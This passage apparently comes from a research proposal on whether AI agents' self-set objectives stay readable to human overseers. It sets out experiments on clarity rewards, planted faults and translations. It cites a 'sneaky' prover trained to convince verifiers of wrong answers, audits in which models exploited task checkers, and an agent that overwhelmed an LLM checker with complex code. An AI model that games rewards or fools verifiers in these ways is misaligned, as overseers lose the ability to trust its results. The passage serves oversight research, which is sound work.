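The main weakness of this design is that it uses small models and simple scenes. Thirteen words can describe most arrangements of two blocks, so vectors may show their advantage only in scenes with ten or more objects. Researchers should repeat the comparison with at least three model sizes and vary the number of objects.

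### What a clearer task costs

The theorem linking drift to reward leaves the size of the loss open. A second experiment could measure a related cost by paying the proposer for clarity:

proposer's reward = p(1 − p) + λ × c

Here p is the solver's success rate, c is a clarity score from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight given to clarity. Researchers would train separate agents with λ at 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. When λ is 0.1, raising clarity from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.05 to the proposer's reward, about as much as moving from tasks the solver completes 28% of the time to tasks it completes 50% of the time.

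People would then read a sample of tasks from each run and predict which outcomes earn a reward. Plotting their accuracy against the solver's ability would show how much ability is lost as tasks become easier to understand. If accuracy rose from 60% to 90% while ability fell by a point or two, developers would have little reason not to keep objectives readable. A large drop in ability would count against a general requirement for readable objectives, especially if the drop grew with the difficulty of the held-out tasks.

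OpenAI researchers measured such a price for mathematical solutions in 2024. In a prover-verifier game, one model writes solutions that a weaker model must be able to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained the two models in rounds on school mathematics problems:

1. The verifier, a much smaller model than the prover, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
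2. The prover receives one of two roles. The helpful role pays for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role pays for incorrect ones that do.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

In the version that worked best, a solution that scored 0.4 above average with the verifier earned 0.4 if it suited the role and −0.4 if it did not. Any solution that scored average or below earned −1.

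Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could follow the solutions by giving 75 people 45 seconds to judge each one, and analysed 15,983 judgements. After the full game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the starting model. But it solved fewer than a prover rewarded only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues called a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the two provers' scores at roughly 60% and 80%.

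Training a solver to write solutions that are easy to check can make it less accurate. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this by separating the two goals. They first trained a solver only to be correct, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a smaller verifier could check.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
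| The same solver with a translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations clearer. They also acknowledge that their version of the ordinary game may have done badly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

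Their translator counts as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. That is enough for mathematics, where a reader can check the translator's argument without knowing how the solver reached its answer. Self-set objectives need a stricter test, because a reader has to know what the original objective rewards.

The clarity score could also distort the second experiment. People cannot score every task during training, so a model would have to, and it may reward something other than clarity. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) compared the scores of several reward models with a measure of how useful one model's reasoning was to another. Across individual pieces of reasoning, the correlations were close to zero, between −0.09 and 0.02. The human results from 2024 are more encouraging, but they depended on the verifier's size. Training worked with verifiers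 that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It produced poorly legible solutions when the verifier was ten times smaller than that range, or as large as the prover.

A clarity score may favour short messages too. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that longer responses were more likely to mention a cue that had influenced the answer, with a correlation of 0.629. A proposer that learned to write short, tidy tasks might leave out the conditions a reviewer most needs. Researchers should therefore keep message length within the same range at every value of λ, and the final readers should be people who took no part in training the clarity score.

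### Planting faults for reviewers to find

In real training pools, nobody knows how many success conditions are faulty, so nobody can calculate what share of them reviewers miss. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* suggests building testbeds with a known true reward and a second reward that makes systematic errors. The third experiment applies this idea to self-set objectives.

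Researchers would write 300 success conditions as programs and put a fault in half of them. One faulty program might accept a stack that the arm is still holding, and another might ignore a cup knocked over on the way. They would then train a neural network to copy each program's outputs, including any faulty ones, so that every condition has a readable and an unreadable version. No reviewer would see both versions of the same condition.

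Each reviewer gets ten minutes, one sentence stating what the condition is for, and software that runs the condition on any outcome they describe. Some reviewers work alone, some work with an AI assistant, and in a third group the AI works alone. A reviewer scores by producing an outcome that the condition judges wrongly, which the software confirms with the correct program. Flagging everything therefore earns nothing, and mistakes the network made while learning to copy the program also count.

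If people with AI help found 90% of the faults planted in success conditions written as programs, but only 40% of those planted in conditions encoded as neural networks, readable conditions would have a clear safety advantage. Similar detection rates would suggest that reviewers can find faults by searching for exploits, whether or not they can read the condition.

There is already some evidence that searching for exploits works. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three frontier models tried to cheat on 1,860 computer tasks without seeing the code that checked them. They succeeded in 409, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of the 89 tasks had an exploit. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a similar audit that found 323 of 1,968 tasks exploitable.

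Deciding which of these successes were cheating still required knowing what the task was for. In the first audit, a language model made the decision and people checked some of its work. Models can be poor at such judgements. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reports that one model identified malicious software patches with only 55.4% accuracy. A goal that an agent invents may come with no statement of purpose, so the experiment should include a group of reviewers who do not receive the sentence.

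Developers have also tested verifiers with deliberately altered answers. *Gaia2* (2026), a set of tasks for AI agents, altered correct sequences of actions in ways that should either leave them correct or make them wrong, then checked whether the verifier classified them correctly. In one training experiment, an agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex strings of code, which overwhelmed the language model that did part of the checking. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching for such errors before training. Its small experiments showed that realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and tool use can lead to high rewards for wrong answers.

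Planted faults may be much easier to find than natural ones, as in audits of language models. According to *Would this change your answer?*, a planted behaviour often shows up in a model's activations as a concept unrelated to the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The causes of natural behaviour are usually ordinary features of the prompt.

To guard against this, researchers could take a third of the faults from engineers, a third from real training runs, and a third from a model rewarded for fooling reviewers, and report the results for each group separately. The sneaky prover is a precedent for the last group. Its mistakes seemed to become harder for people to spot over the rounds. But this was a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. Reviewers who know that half the conditions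 are faulty will also look harder than they would in ordinary work, so some should receive a set in which only one in 20 is faulty.

### Predicting rewards from a translation

If people could rely on translations of unreadable objectives, the objectives themselves might not need to be readable. The fourth experiment tests whether a translation helps people predict what the objective will reward.

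Suppose an agent trains on a goal given as 16 numbers. One group of people watches 20 past attempts and learns which earned a reward. Another group sees the same attempts and also reads an English translation of the goal. Both groups then look at 50 new outcomes and predict which will earn a reward, and the software marks their predictions by running the success condition.

The score adapts a formula from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who used it for explanations that language models give of their own answers:

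score = (accuracy with the translation − accuracy from past behaviour alone) ÷ (1 − accuracy from past behaviour alone)

A score of 1 means the translation removed every error, 0 means it added nothing, and a negative score means it misled people. In this invented example, 40 of the new outcomes resemble the past attempts and ten do not.

| New outcomes | Past behaviour only | With the translation | Score |
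|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ordinary | 65% correct | 85% correct | 0.57 |
| 10 unusual | 40% correct | 35% correct | −0.08 |
| All 50 | 60% correct | 75% correct | 0.38 |

The overall score looks respectable, but the translation made people slightly worse at predicting unusual outcomes, where a harmful reward is most likely to go unnoticed. Researchers should therefore report scores for ordinary and unusual outcomes separately. The person who chooses the outcomes should not have read the translation.

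Two more groups would help to interpret the result. One would read a translation of a different goal, written in the same style, to test whether any confident description changes how people guess. The other would read the programs for goals that have both a readable program and a vector. If program readers scored 0.90 and translation readers 0.85, on unusual outcomes as well as ordinary ones, that would count strongly against requiring readable objectives. If translation readers scored near zero, that would support the requirement, since reviewers relying on translations would know little more than people who had only watched the agent.

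Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of related questions, such as whether two patients with slightly different records had heart disease. The models' explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, but 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let its car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women switched places, it swerved into the men.

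All the predictors in that study were language models, and people seem to gain less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a score of about 0.05 on the formula above. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Reviewers who become much more confident but hardly more accurate may approve objectives they would otherwise have questioned, so the experiment should also record confidence.

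Hong and Roth also found that a language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Using models instead of human readers would make the fourth experiment much cheaper, but it would not show whether people understood the translation.

The comparison with past behaviour is essential because a good guess can be mistaken for insight. *Would this change your answer?* re-examines four published cases in which English descriptions of a model's activations had revealed the cause of its behaviour, including the training data that made Claude answer in Russian. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The activation descriptions may still have helped the original investigators, but these cases do not show that anyone needed them.

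It is also unclear which model should write the translation. Mayne and colleagues found that models explained their own answers better than other models did, including stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* trained pairs of models to predict both their own and each other's behaviour, and found no advantage for a model predicting itself. The experiment could test translations from both the agent's own model and an outside one.

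*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests the same predictor before and after showing it the explanation. This suits a language model, which can start afresh each time, but people might do better the second time because they have thought about the question for longer. Showing the explanation to only one of two separate groups avoids this problem, provided the study covers enough goals. A hundred goals with 20 readers each would be much more informative than one goal with 2,000 readers.

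### Following the tasks through a long run

Most self-play experiments end too early to show whether their tasks become unreadable. For the fifth experiment, researchers would continue 40 of the runs for at least 10,000 rounds, 20 that use English sentences and 20 that use vectors. They would save 200 tasks at rounds 100, 1,000 and 10,000, with a translation of each vector, and have people predict the rewards.

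A fall in accuracy could mean that the wording had become obscure or just that the tasks were new. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness helps separate the two, because it compares an observer who has stopped learning with one who continues. In the notation of Sheth and colleagues, L(M_t, A) is the error an observer makes about product A after studying everything up to time t, and t < t′ < t\*. If the products are novel, an observer who stops learning at t makes a larger error on some later product A_t\* than on A_t′, so on average L(M_t, A_t′) < L(M_t, A_t\*). If they are learnable, an observer who continues learning until t′ makes a smaller error on A_t\*, so on average L(M_t′, A_t\*) < L(M_t, A_t\*).

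The experiment would compare people who studied only the first 100 rounds with people who studied everything up to round 9,000. Suppose the first group predicts 90% of rewards correctly at round 1,000 and 70% at round 10,000. If the second group gets 88% at round 10,000, the tasks have changed but people can still learn to read them. If the second group also gets 70%, the tasks have become less readable.

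The same runs would show whether inspecting early tasks helps predict later ones. For each run, researchers would compare the share of unwanted tasks in the first 100 rounds with the share in the last 1,000. With 20 runs, a correlation below about 0.44 could easily be chance. A high correlation in the vector runs would weaken the case for readable objectives, because developers could check a run's early behaviour and predict the rest. If the correlation were low, reviewers would have to keep checking throughout the run, which is much easier if they can read the tasks. If the English sentences became as hard to interpret as the vectors, requiring proposers to write in English would offer only temporary protection.

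In their 2024 prover-verifier study, Kirchner and colleagues ran a short version of this experiment on solutions rather than objectives. They rewarded one prover only for correct answers and showed people its solutions after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. People judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than those of the starting model. The prover had begun to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training much of its text was unintelligible, although its answers were still correct.

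People cannot read every saved task in 40 long runs, so an automated measure would have to cover the rest. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking whether a person can follow a model's reasoning and whether it includes all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. The second property applies well to self-set tasks, where it means that the message includes every condition that affects the reward. A model could score both properties after each round, and people could check its scores at the three main points.

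A run also has to keep producing new tasks, or there is no change to measure. Yu and colleagues report that two Qwen mathematics models improved for three rounds of training on their own answers, from 37.1 to 40.3 and from 45.3 to 50.6, and then gained little or got worse. They also scored the variety of tasks that models wrote by estimating the number of distinct kinds. The most varied model scored 12.0 when it wrote 1,000 tasks with no examples, while a set of tasks based on a collection of examples scored 29.1. Researchers could track this score during the long runs and add outside examples when it fell, giving the same examples to the sentence and vector runs.

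Later tasks will probably be harder, and people may misread a hard task even if its wording is clear. To separate difficulty from readability, researchers should compare tasks that the solver completes equally often and have readers judge a fixed set of human-written tasks of increasing difficulty. They should also shuffle tasks from different rounds so that readers' practice or tiredness is not mistaken for a change in the tasks.
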